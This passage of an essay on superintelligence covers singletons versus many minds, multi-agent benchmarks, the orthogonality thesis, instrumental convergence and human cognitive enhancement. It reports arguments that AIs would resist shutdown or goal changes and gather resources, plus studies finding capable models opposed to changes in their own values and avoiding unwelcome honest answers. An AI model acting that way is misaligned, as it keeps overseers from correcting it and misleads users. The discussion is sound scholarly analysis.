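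One mind could become dominant if whoever first builds a superintelligence uses their lead to stop everyone else from catching up. This is more likely the faster the leader's capability grows. If capability doubles every month, a rival six months behind has a sixty-fourth of the leader's capability, but if it doubles every two years, the rival has 84%.

A single authority also has no rivals to conflict with. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which competing colonists race for the stars and burn up the resources they are racing for. A singleton could forbid that race and end arms races too. If the authority is also a single mind, it has all its memories in one place, whereas the members of a group have to share what they know through messages, which leave much of it out.

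Against this, Bostrom points out that when a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. If one state among many stagnates, others can overtake it and its people can leave. A similar argument applies to beliefs. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agent never leaves its routine, so it never discovers that another would have been better. If it had a neighbour with different starting beliefs, it might learn from watching the neighbour try something else.

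A singleton need not be one mind, though. Bostrom says it could contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. The "machine singular" in *Not Machines Plural, Machine Singular* (Anderson, 2015) is also a collective. Anderson, the curator of the TED conferences, thinks people and their devices are becoming one immense connected brain. He reasons that a society can be smarter than a person, which is also the main argument for expecting many minds.

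### Intelligence as a society

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of group. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and law turned some of it into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy, so in that respect the system was more intelligent than he was. *Among The Machines, Not Within The Machines* (Ridley, 2015) makes a similar point about pencils, which take thousands of people to make, none of whom knows the whole process.

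Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with trillions of AI agents. They think these agents will need something like courts and markets, with defined roles, because nobody can correct billions of agents one at a time.

The historical argument leaves out that individual brains also improved, roughly tripling in size over about three million years of our ancestors' evolution. Cooperation was the main way for people to go further because a brain can't copy its memories into another brain or grow larger than a skull allows. A machine can copy its memories and add hardware, so the past is a weaker guide to what machines will do.

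In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler gave a different reason to expect many systems. He argued that AI companies would develop services for particular tasks, such as translating, designing chips or training other AI systems. He thought these services could together do everything people want from a superintelligence, though none would have long-term goals of its own. Since then companies have mostly built general models and sold them as agents, which counts against part of his forecast. But each agent usually works on a limited task with a limited budget, much as he described. His argument is weakest for jobs that require pursuing one aim for years, because a customer may prefer a single agent to a hundred services that need managing.

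Bostrom and Evans's team disagree less than it seems, because trillions of agents under one effective constitution would be both a society and a singleton. Evans and colleagues reject a single concentration of intelligence that regulates itself, and they think the idea of one giant mind leads to policies meant to prevent a technology that may never exist.

### Do groups have a general intelligence?

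The statistics that led Spearman to g can also be applied to groups. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, studied 699 people in small groups. In the first study, 40 groups of three did five tasks together, including brainstorming, visual puzzles and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.28, and a single factor accounted for 43% of the variance. A group's score on this factor correlated at 0.52 with how well it then played checkers against a computer. In a second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, the first factor accounted for 44% of the variance.

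Across both studies, the factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the highest scorer (0.19). It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.26), and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking.

Woolley and colleagues note that a first factor explaining 43% of the variance is typical of individual intelligence tests, but this comparison is too generous because the percentage depends on the number of tasks. With five tasks, each factor would explain about 20% even if the scores were unrelated. An average correlation of 0.28 raises the first factor's share to about 42%, but the same correlation across ten tasks would give only 35%. The average correlation is the better figure to compare, and 0.28 is well below the 0.45 to 0.50 that Ilić and Gignac give for individuals.

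Researchers have since disagreed about how much the factor explains and whether there is just one. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and again found strong support for a general factor, but the researchers had run all the studies themselves and used one set of tests. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) pooled eight samples with 857 groups and found that the factor correlated at only 0.26 with performance on other tasks. *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Crede and Howardson, 2017) argued that the evidence for the factor was insufficient, and *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (Woolley, Kim and Malone, 2018) replied to it.

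Bates and Gupta (2016) disagree most sharply. In *Smart groups of smart people*, they argue that a group's intelligence comes from its members' IQs. In their studies, average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Chance alone can't explain the gap between that result and a correlation of 0.15 across 192 groups, so the two teams were probably measuring different things. In *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) cite a review that found a single factor for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, but several factors for tasks that involve planning or conflict. Their own experiment favoured two factors, but it included only 29 groups, too few to settle much.

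Even a well-established group factor would show only that some groups are better than others at many things, not that a group does better than its best member working alone.

### One AI agent against several

AI agents make that comparison easier, because researchers can give one agent and a team the same model, tools and amount of computation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) did this in 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, using a single agent and four kinds of team. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In the other three, the agents debated, worked under a coordinator, or did both. The last two columns of the table show how much better or worse the best and worst kinds of team did than the single agent.

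| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The financial work is easy to divide. One agent can read a company's official filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent did any necessary work. Every message also used up part of the team's budget for thinking,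 which Kim and colleagues call a "coordination tax". Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of team, using several agents had almost no effect (−0.3%).

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The exact threshold is uncertain because its statistical support weakens once the analysis accounts for having only six sets of tasks. The newest models they tested were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are about a year old. Better models may need less help on these tasks, but people will also give them harder ones.

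*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) compares two ways to use a larger computing budget, strengthening one agent or running more of them. Suppose four agents estimate a quantity and we average their answers. If their errors are independent and don't lean in one direction, the result has a quarter of one agent's average squared error. Giving one agent four times the computation is worse if that only halves its squared error, but better if it cuts it to an eighth.

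Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging their answers doesn't remove shared mistakes. Diversity might help, as Evans and colleagues expect, but it didn't do so much in a small trial by Kim and colleagues. Mixed teams did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams of only the stronger model when they worked under a coordinator, and 2 points better when they debated.

### How distance divides a mind

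The parts of a larger mind are also further apart. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, so a signal can cross a brain 15 centimetres wide in roughly a millisecond, although many fibres in the brain are much slower. When a neuron fires 200 times a second, its firings are five milliseconds apart, so a fast signal can cross the whole brain between one firing and the next.

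Electronic parts can perform a billion steps a second, and light travels only 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. For a signal to cross such a machine in a fifth of the time a step takes, as it does in the brain, the machine could be at most 6 centimetres wide. A larger machine has to run more slowly or let its parts perform many steps before they receive signals from each other.

The table gives the shortest possible delays and how long they would seem to a mind that thought a million times as fast as we do.

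| Distance a signal crosses | One-way delay | How long it would seem |
|---|---|---|
| A computer as wide as the Earth | 42 milliseconds | 12 hours |
| A room-temperature shell around the Sun | 28 minutes | 54 years |
| From the Sun to the nearest star | 4.2 years | 4.2 million years |
| The galaxy | about 100,000 years | 100 billion years |

To the Earth-sized mind, sending a question to its far side and getting the answer would seem to take almost a day. If it waited for a reply before every decision, it would waste nearly all its speed. It would do better to let each region decide most things for itself and exchange summaries with the others. The regions would then learn different things and sometimes act on outdated information, even if they shared every goal. Similarly, in January 1815, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after negotiators in Europe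 had signed a peace treaty, because the news hadn't reached them.

How much signal delays matter depends on the work. A mind the size of the solar system could divide a search among its parts and hear back only from the one that succeeded. But if 5% of a job has to happen step by step, dividing the rest among unlimited parts can't make the job more than 20 times as fast, and signal delays reduce the gain further.

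Distance also weakens the case for a stable singleton. If a colony 100 light years away rebels, the centre doesn't find out for 100 years, and its response takes at least another 100 years to arrive. The centre could try to prevent this by sending out copies of itself with the same goals and rules agreed in advance. Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows this, since he counts agents who share fundamental values as one agency. But the copies would have to keep those values through thousands of years of separate experience.

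### A mind as large as the universe

Some writers imagine a single mind on a much larger scale. The Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin believed that human thought was forming a layer around the Earth, which he called the noosphere. He also believed that evolution was drawing minds towards an "Omega Point", where they would unite but remain individuals, and he identified this point with God. Ray Kurzweil predicts in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that intelligence from Earth will spread outwards and turn ordinary matter into computers until the universe "wakes up".

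Both ideas are speculation. Connecting people doesn't ensure that their thinking converges, even if the internet may look like a noosphere, and Teilhard's end point rests on his faith. Kurzweil's prediction needs a way around the signal delays. He suggests that a future civilisation might get past the speed of light, but there is no evidence that this is possible. If a thought takes half a second, a signal could cross the brain 500 times during it. With as many crossings per thought, a mind the size of the galaxy would need 50 million years for each thought and could have only about 100 before the Sun burns out. A mind the size of the universe is even less plausible, because space is expanding at an accelerating rate and distant groups of galaxies will eventually be unable to exchange signals. Bostrom allows for many singletons in that situation.

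### Is the difference only a matter of description?

What counts as one mind is unclear even in present systems. Evans and colleagues describe a study of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning contains debates, with questions and corrections passing between different points of view. The debates appeared when training rewarded the models only for correct answers, and the researchers improved accuracy on hard problems by encouraging them. Evans and colleagues call this a "society of thought". Kim and colleagues could agree with them about everything the models do but would still count each model as a single agent, because one model does all the reasoning in one sequence with one memory.

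*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) shows that one agent with a library of skills can perform almost as well as a team of agents with less computation, until the library contains too many similar skills for the agent to choose reliably. Sorting the skills into a hierarchy helps, but the agent then starts to resemble an organisation with departments, which makes the distinction between one mind and many even less clear.

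The biologist Michael Levin thinks all minds consist of smaller agents. In his account, each cell pursues small goals, such as keeping its own chemistry stable, and cells that exchange electrical signals can pursue larger goals together. In 2010 he and his colleagues briefly blocked the channels between cells in pieces of flatworm, and some pieces grew a head at each end. Weeks later, the researchers cut the two-headed worms without blocking the channels, and the pieces still grew two heads, although their genes hadn't changed. Levin takes this as evidence that the tissue as a whole remembers what shape to build. One can object that "goal" and "memory" are only metaphors here, as they would be for a thermostat. Levin accepts the comparison to a thermostat, because he thinks agency comes in degrees.

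The parts of a human mind can also stop working together when the connection between them fails. In the 1960s Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga studied people after surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the halves of their brains to treat epilepsy. When a picture reached only the right half, the person often reported seeing nothing, because the left half usually controls speech. But the person could still pick out the matching object with their left hand. Researchers still disagree about whether such a person has one mind or two.

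Other questions about a system don't depend on how many minds we count in it. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of a model that merge their memories every midnight. We could call them one mind or a thousand, and could reasonably answer differently at midnight than in the evening. But if someone tricks one copy into emptying a customer's account, it matters whether the others can notice and stop the theft. Copies of the same network would probably all fall for the same trick, so they share the main weakness Bostrom sees in a singleton, even if none of them is in charge.

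## What would a maximal intelligence value?

What the most capable intelligence did would depend on what it wanted, whether it was one mind or many. Some philosophers expect that a mind that understood everything would also be good, while others think it could just as well devote itself to making paperclips. They disagree partly about what intelligence includes. If it is only skill at finding ways to achieve goals, we can't infer a mind's goals from its intelligence. If it also includes judging which goals are worth pursuing, a mind with pointless goals isn't fully intelligent, however good it is at achieving them.

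Legg and Hutter's formula fits the first view, because the reward comes from outside the agent. Geudens (2026) takes the second view in *AGI is missing two kinds of intelligence* and argues that definitions of AGI should require "normative generality", the ability to re-examine the goals and values a system started with. By that standard, a machine that turned the world into paperclips wouldn't be generally intelligent. It might still outwit everyone who tried to stop it, so the practical question remains under either definition.

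### Any goal for any mind

Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike money, which most people want for what it buys. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. On this view, a superintelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

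The thesis draws support from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Knowing that a train leaves at noon gets you to the station only if you want to catch it. If Hume was right, a mind could learn every fact, including facts about what is good, and still not act on them without a suitable desire. But Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire might outweigh them, or a mind might become extremely intelligent without ever forming them.

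Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom can agree, because the man might still be very good at moving his pain to Tuesdays, and so be intelligent despite his irrational preference.

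In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, which is that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One of his examples is AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which would use the same procedure to plan how to make paperclips or destroy them, depending on which it was rewarded for. AIXI is impossible to run, but Armstrong argues that physically possible agents could have arbitrary goals too.

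### Possible minds and likely ones

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the modest claim that hostile minds are possible and then reason as if they had shown something stronger, which makes hostile AI seem more likely than the evidence warrants. Bostrom himself notes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence whatever goal one likes.

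He added that a machine whose only goal is to calculate more digits of pi is probably easier to build than one with human values. This was plausible in 2012, when many people imagined programmers writing a machine's goals in code, since "calculate more digits" is much easier to write down than "be kind". It is less obvious for language models, which learn from human writing and can describe kindness in detail, although that doesn't guarantee they will be kind.

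*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. That may well be right about evolved creatures, since an animal that cleverly pursued useless goals would leave few descendants. But engineers can train a machine that has no such evolutionary history, and even if a mind like the one in the scenario is unlikely, it is still possible.

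Which goals an intelligence can have also depends on its environment. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a weak version of the thesis, on which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment, from a strong version, on which nearly every pairing is possible in every environment. The strong version seems to be false. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) imagines a paperclip maximiser captured by a more powerful AI. The captor offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser changes its goal to preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip the captor can find if it refuses. The maximiser gives up its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

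### Different goals, similar means

Bostrom also argued that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, which he called instrumental convergence. A machine that calculates pi and a machine that looks for a malaria cure would both do better if nobody switched them off or changed their goals, and if they had more knowledge, better technology, and more energy and matter. Stephen Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "basic drives". Bostrom avoids the word because an agent can have good reasons to do something without feeling any urge to do it, as most people do when they fill in tax returns.

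Even a modest goal can lead a machine to use a lot of resources. Suppose a machine's goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can count them again, and then build better instruments to check the count. If each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the tenth check achieves almost nothing, but it is still worth doing if it has no downside and the machine has nothing better to do. Designers who anticipate this problem could avoid it by giving the machine a reason to stop, such as a preference for using few resources.

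Convergence has exceptions. For example, an agent with reliable advisers needs less intelligence of its own. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. A growing intelligence might likewise stop growing once further thought no longer helped it get what it wanted.

Agents would usually also protect their final goals, since a future self that wanted something else would be less likely to achieve them. People don't always do this. Someone may decide to have a child, expecting to come to care about the child in a way they don't yet. Perhaps they already have a deeper goal of becoming a loving parent, or perhaps people don't have fixed final goals. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) points out that Bostrom's replies to critics rely on final goals that are stable and overwhelming. Engineers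 might be able to build a mind with such goals, but it isn't obvious that a mind would develop them on its own.

### Would a mind that knew what was right do it?

Kant held that more rational beings understand better what is moral and are more strongly moved to do it. This would protect us from a superintelligence only if three claims are true. There must be moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion (moral realism), a sufficiently intelligent mind must be able to discover them, and knowing them must move it to act on them (moral internalism). Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If we gave each claim a 70% chance and treated them as independent, the chance that all three hold would be about 34%, which is worth taking seriously but too low to rely on. *Against Coercion* (2026) says that if moral realism is true, people and AI have a "decent chance" of agreeing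 on values but are not certain to, because it is still unclear what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them.

The claim about motivation may be the hardest to defend. Häggström considers a machine whose only goal is to win at Go. It might learn that killing everyone violates the Ten Commandments and still care only about Go. Similarly, an atheist historian can know what a religion forbids without feeling bound by it. A moral realist can answer that the historian knows only what believers consider wrong, and that knowing something really is wrong would be different. But Bostrom thinks intelligence might not guarantee that second kind of knowledge, because a mind could plan perfectly and still lack some faculty needed to grasp moral facts fully.

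Minds that agreed about morality might not be good for us either. In his 2014 book, Bostrom considers what would happen if maximising pleasure were the morally right thing to do. A superintelligence might then turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is almost certainly not a human brain. He suggests a compromise of turning everything into hedonium except a preserve for humans, such as the Milky Way.

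Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures a mind's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals and asks where such paths can end. If the orthogonality thesis is right, they can end almost anywhere, and if moral convergence is right, they all end in the same place. But they might also end in one of a dozen places, depending on where the mind started, or never end because reflection keeps changing the goal.

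### Must full understanding include feeling?

Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, argues that a mind can't fully understand the world without understanding what others feel. Some people have mirror-touch synaesthesia, which means that when they see someone else get hurt, they feel something like the pain themselves. Pearce's "full-spectrum superintelligence" would have a far stronger version of this ability, so it couldn't casually hurt anyone. (He expects such minds to come from redesigned human biology, because he thinks digital computers can't feel.)

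He acknowledges the objection that sociopaths can score highly on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer, but don't care. He answers that they know it only from the outside. Someone else's agony is as real as one's own, and he considers failing to grasp this an intellectual error, like believing that the world revolves around oneself.

This is plausible for people who have never really imagined what they are doing to someone. But a sociopath could accept that the victim's pain is just as real as his own and still care only about his own. If he felt the victim's pain himself, he would have a reason to stop feeling it, but he could do that by dulling his empathy. Pearce could reply that the sociopath would then understand less, but a mind that doesn't value understanding for its own sake might accept that loss. Pearce also suggests that even a benevolent superintelligence might rearrange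 our matter into a "blissful smart angel" rather than leave us as we are.

### One word, two kinds of intelligence

The usual argument that AI could end humanity has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond our control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. In the first it means general intelligence like ours, only greater, while in the second it means only skill at finding means to a goal. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow.

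Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary descendant of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo itself plays superbly but is no threat, because it considers only the board. To become dangerous, its descendant would have to think more widely and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of that thought couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. People can step back from their goals and revise them, so a more intelligent mind should be able to do the same.

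Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could consider whether some things are more important than winning, but denies that it would have to accept this. It can also consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence helps it reject the idea. If "important" means whatever leads to more wins, then the claim that some things are more important than winning is false. Müller and Cannon would call this relativism about goals, and they want people who argue this way to acknowledge and defend it. Häggström concedes that his argument is partly circular, because he assumes that stable final goals are possible, which wouldn't be true if moral knowledge could always change them.

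The two thoughts do seem to need different standards. The machine can work out why the off switch matters just from what would help it win, but it needs some other standard to conclude that winning isn't worthwhile. People have many such standards because they want many things. Someone raised to count sand would also want food and company, and might start to question whether the counting was worthwhile. A machine with only one goal would have nothing to weigh against it. Müller and Cannon are right that the usual argument doesn't prove its conclusion, but they haven't shown where a machine would get the second standard. They also accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage.

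### An intellect that pursues nothing

Aristotle's perfect mind needs none of Bostrom's instrumental goals. In Book XII of the *Metaphysics*, he describes a divine intellect that keeps the heavens moving without itself moving, as a loved person can move a lover without doing anything. It is always thinking, because a mind that could fall asleep would be less than perfect. If its thoughts depended on something better than itself, it wouldn't be the best thing there is, and if they changed, they could change only for the worse. Aristotle concludes that it thinks about itself, an activity he calls thought of thought.

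In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he adds that it would be ridiculous to imagine the gods signing contracts or being brave in battle. He concludes that contemplation is the only activity worthy of them, and that the best human life resembles theirs as far as it can. Interpreters disagree about whether this intellect knows anything of our world. Aquinas thought it does, because by understanding itself it understands everything that depends on it.

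This mind has no reason to acquire resources because it lacks nothing and nothing can harm it. A machine that valued only contemplation, however, would need electricity, and might take other people's to go on contemplating.

For human affairs, Aristotle distinguished cleverness, the ability to reach whatever target one sets, from practical wisdom, which also requires a good target and so is impossible for a villain. He could therefore have accepted the orthogonality thesis for cleverness and rejected it for practical wisdom.

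### Compassion as part of intelligence

In a 2026 City News Service report on his views about AI, Bai Tongdong makes a similar distinction from a Confucian starting point. AlphaGo mastered Go but never decided that Go was worth playing. Bai argues that human intelligence involves compassion and moral judgement as well as achieving objectives that others have set. No rulebook, however long, can replace these two capacities, which people develop through practical wisdom, moral feeling and dealing with each other.

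Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BC, thought that the beginnings of these abilities are inborn. He said that anyone who sees a child about to fall into a well feels alarm and compassion before thinking of winning praise or pleasing the parents. Compassion is one of the four beginnings he named, and he said that wisdom grows from another, the sense of right and wrong. All four still need cultivation. After a king spared a frightened ox on its way to sacrifice, Mencius told him that he had enough compassion to rule well but had yet to extend it to his people.

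A Confucian can agree with Bostrom that a machine might be superb at pursuing a worthless end, but deny that this makes it wise. The remaining disagreement is about how a machine could acquire good judgement. Mencius thought people develop it by cultivating inborn compassion, which would be discouraging if machines have none. The later Confucian Xunzi thought that people aren't naturally good and become so through training and deliberate effort, which is a more useful account for engineers.

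### What AI models seem to prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. More capable models were more consistent. The largest ones had circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples. The models' preferences also became more alike as capability grew.

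Reassuringly, more capable models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force, but they were also more opposed to future changes in their own values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones, which nobody had intended.

A model can consistently prefer an outcome without working harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, also found consistent preferences in seven models, then tested whether the models would work for what they preferred. They gave the models writing and translation tasks and said a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges compared the work each model did for outcomes it had ranked high and low, and preferred the work for the high-ranked outcome 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to do well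 raised the figure to 77%, so they had room to improve.

These results are evidence against treating survey answers as goals, but a preference can affect what a model chooses without affecting how hard it works. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between real tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious work and questions whose honest answers the user wouldn't like. Again, more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences.

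Mazeika and colleagues suspect that more capable models come to prefer similar things because their training data overlap. Students who had all read the same books might likewise agree more the better they read them. Moral realists might instead take the agreement as a sign that the models are discovering the same moral truths, but a preference for Japanese lives over American ones looks more like an accident of training.

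Researchers could better separate these explanations by training increasingly capable models on texts with very different values and checking whether the models' values still converged. If they did, moral convergence would become more plausible. But the orthogonality thesis is only that minds with almost any goal are possible, so no number of benevolent models would refute it. A very capable model with cruel goals would show that such a mind is possible at that level of intelligence, but believers in moral convergence could still expect a more intelligent one to change its goals.

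## What would the final form of human intelligence be?

Engineers can choose a machine's hardware and may be able to choose its goals, but people already have goals and a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering. Human intelligence might stop at the limits of that brain, or genetics and machines might help it go further. On an older view, a more powerful brain would do little to perfect human intelligence, because people lack wisdom more than mental power.

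### How large a brain could get

Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, thinks neither energy use nor the birth canal is the decisive limit on brain size. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and 60% in newborns, whose heads also have to fit through the birth canal. But blood could probably keep a brain fed and cool until it was at least ten times its present size, and more of its growth could happen after birth.

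Hofman considers wiring the bigger problem. If every unit in a network sends a fibre to every other, ten units need 90 fibres and 100 units need 9,900. Brains avoid most of this wiring by connecting mainly neighbours, but the long fibres still take up a larger share of the space as brains grow. They fill 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of ours, and would fill about half of a brain twice as large as ours. Signals also have to travel further in a larger brain. *Biology, geometry and information* explains that thicker fibres carry signals faster, but fewer of them fit.

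In Hofman's model, the processing capacity of a brain like ours peaks at a volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times today's, but capacity at that peak would be only about one and a half times ours. That estimate extends a trend among monkeys, apes and humans to brains larger than any primate has ever had, and assumes that the basic design stays the same. Design matters a great deal, since birds match many mammals in intelligence despite having much smaller brains. Among people, brain size correlates at about 0.33 with cognitive ability, so it accounts for only about 11% of the differences in that ability.

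### Why aren't we smarter already?

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, propose asking of any enhancement why we haven't already evolved to have it. They think a good answer takes one of three forms:

- Conditions have changed. Extra brain growth in infancy would have cost our ancestors food they couldn't spare, but most people in rich countries can spare it. Caesarean sections have also made large heads less dangerous.
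- Evolution favoured whatever left more descendants, and we may want something else.
- We have tools that evolution lacked. It could never have added a silicon chip to a brain, however useful the chip might have been.

A drug that slightly prolonged brain growth would pass this test, but a drug that let people sleep less would be less likely to, because sleep does more than save energy. Pearce, who is enthusiastic about rewriting our genes, gives an example of a hidden drawback. Mice with extra copies of a gene for a brain receptor learn better but also seem more sensitive to pain.

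Test scores have risen a long way without any change to the brain's design. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found that scores rose about 2.8 IQ points a decade between 1909 and 2013. By today's standards, an average person in 1909 would have scored about 71, yet nobody thinks half the population had a serious intellectual disability. James Flynn, after whom psychologists named the rise, thought that schooling and modern work had taught people to reason about abstract categories and hypothetical cases, which helps on the tests. Better nutrition and health probably helped too.

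In some countries the rise in scores has reversed. Among Norwegian conscripts, scores peaked for men born in the mid-1970s and then fell. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found the same fall from older to younger brothers, so neither immigration nor changes in which families have more children can explain it. In the United States, Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues found that between 2006 and 2018 scores fell in verbal reasoning and in completing series, but rose in mentally rotating shapes. If circumstances can move scores this much in both directions, most people have probably never been close to the limit of the brain they were born with.

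### Choosing among embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually have several embryos and can choose which to implant. A polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants, could help them choose. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) calculated what parents could gain by choosing the embryo with the best genes for intelligence. They assumed that genetic differences between one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5).

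To gain that much, parents would have to know exactly how the embryos' genes differ in their effects. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used the scores available at the time, which explained only about 4% of the variance in intelligence. It predicted a gain of about 3 points from choosing the best of ten embryos, or 2.5 from the best of five, a typical number of embryos for one cycle of IVF. By the paper's formula, even 1,000 embryos would give only 1.7 times the gain from ten.

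Better scores increase the gain, which rises with the square root of the variance they explain. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* describes a score that explains 16.4%, almost four times as much. That should double the gain from selecting among ten embryos, to about 6 points. The genetics blog post *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* had given about the same figure as an upper bound for this kind of predictor.

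A score can look more useful for choosing embryos than it is if it partly reflects advantages that whole families share, because one couple's embryos don't differ in those. UC Davis reports that the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings, and almost none among people of colour. The new intelligence score kept 88% of its strength when the researchers compared siblings. That is much more encouraging, but the company behind the score hasn't released its algorithm, so outsiders can't check the result.

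Even an accurate average gives a particular couple little assurance about their own child. Karavani and colleagues considered a case in which the genetic score explains 15% of the variance in IQ and two average parents choose the highest-scoring of ten embryos. The child's expected IQ is 106, but the likely range is 88 to 125, and there is about a one in four chance that it will be below 100. *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work*, in Science News, reports that the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven of 28 real families.

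Companies sell this embryo screening anyway. Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) reports that they charge up to $50,000, plus the cost of IVF, and have scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents. In the same article, the medical geneticist Susan Klugman warns that parents who select for one trait could also unknowingly select for a disease. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that such screening isn't ready for clinical use, and its ethics committee opposes using it for nonmedical traits. Live Science (2026) reports that the UK, Germany and France have banned the screening, though with loopholes.

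Six points is about how much average scores rose every 21 years in the twentieth century. Shulman and Bostrom think selection could have large effects over many generations. Those effects could come sooner if scientists learn to make eggs and sperm from stem cells, because a couple could then go through several rounds of selection without raising a child in between. The resulting child would still have a human brain, with its wiring problem.

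### Implants and copied brains

An implant could let a brain draw on hardware outside the skull. So far, implants mostly restore abilities that people have lost. In 2024 the company Neuralink reported that its first user, who is paralysed, could control a cursor at 8 bits a second. That year, researchers at the University of California, Davis decoded the attempted speech of a man with motor neurone disease at about 32 words a minute with 97% accuracy. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute. In 2025 the company Paradromics claimed more than 200 bits a second, but that rate was for identifying the tones that sheep were hearing.

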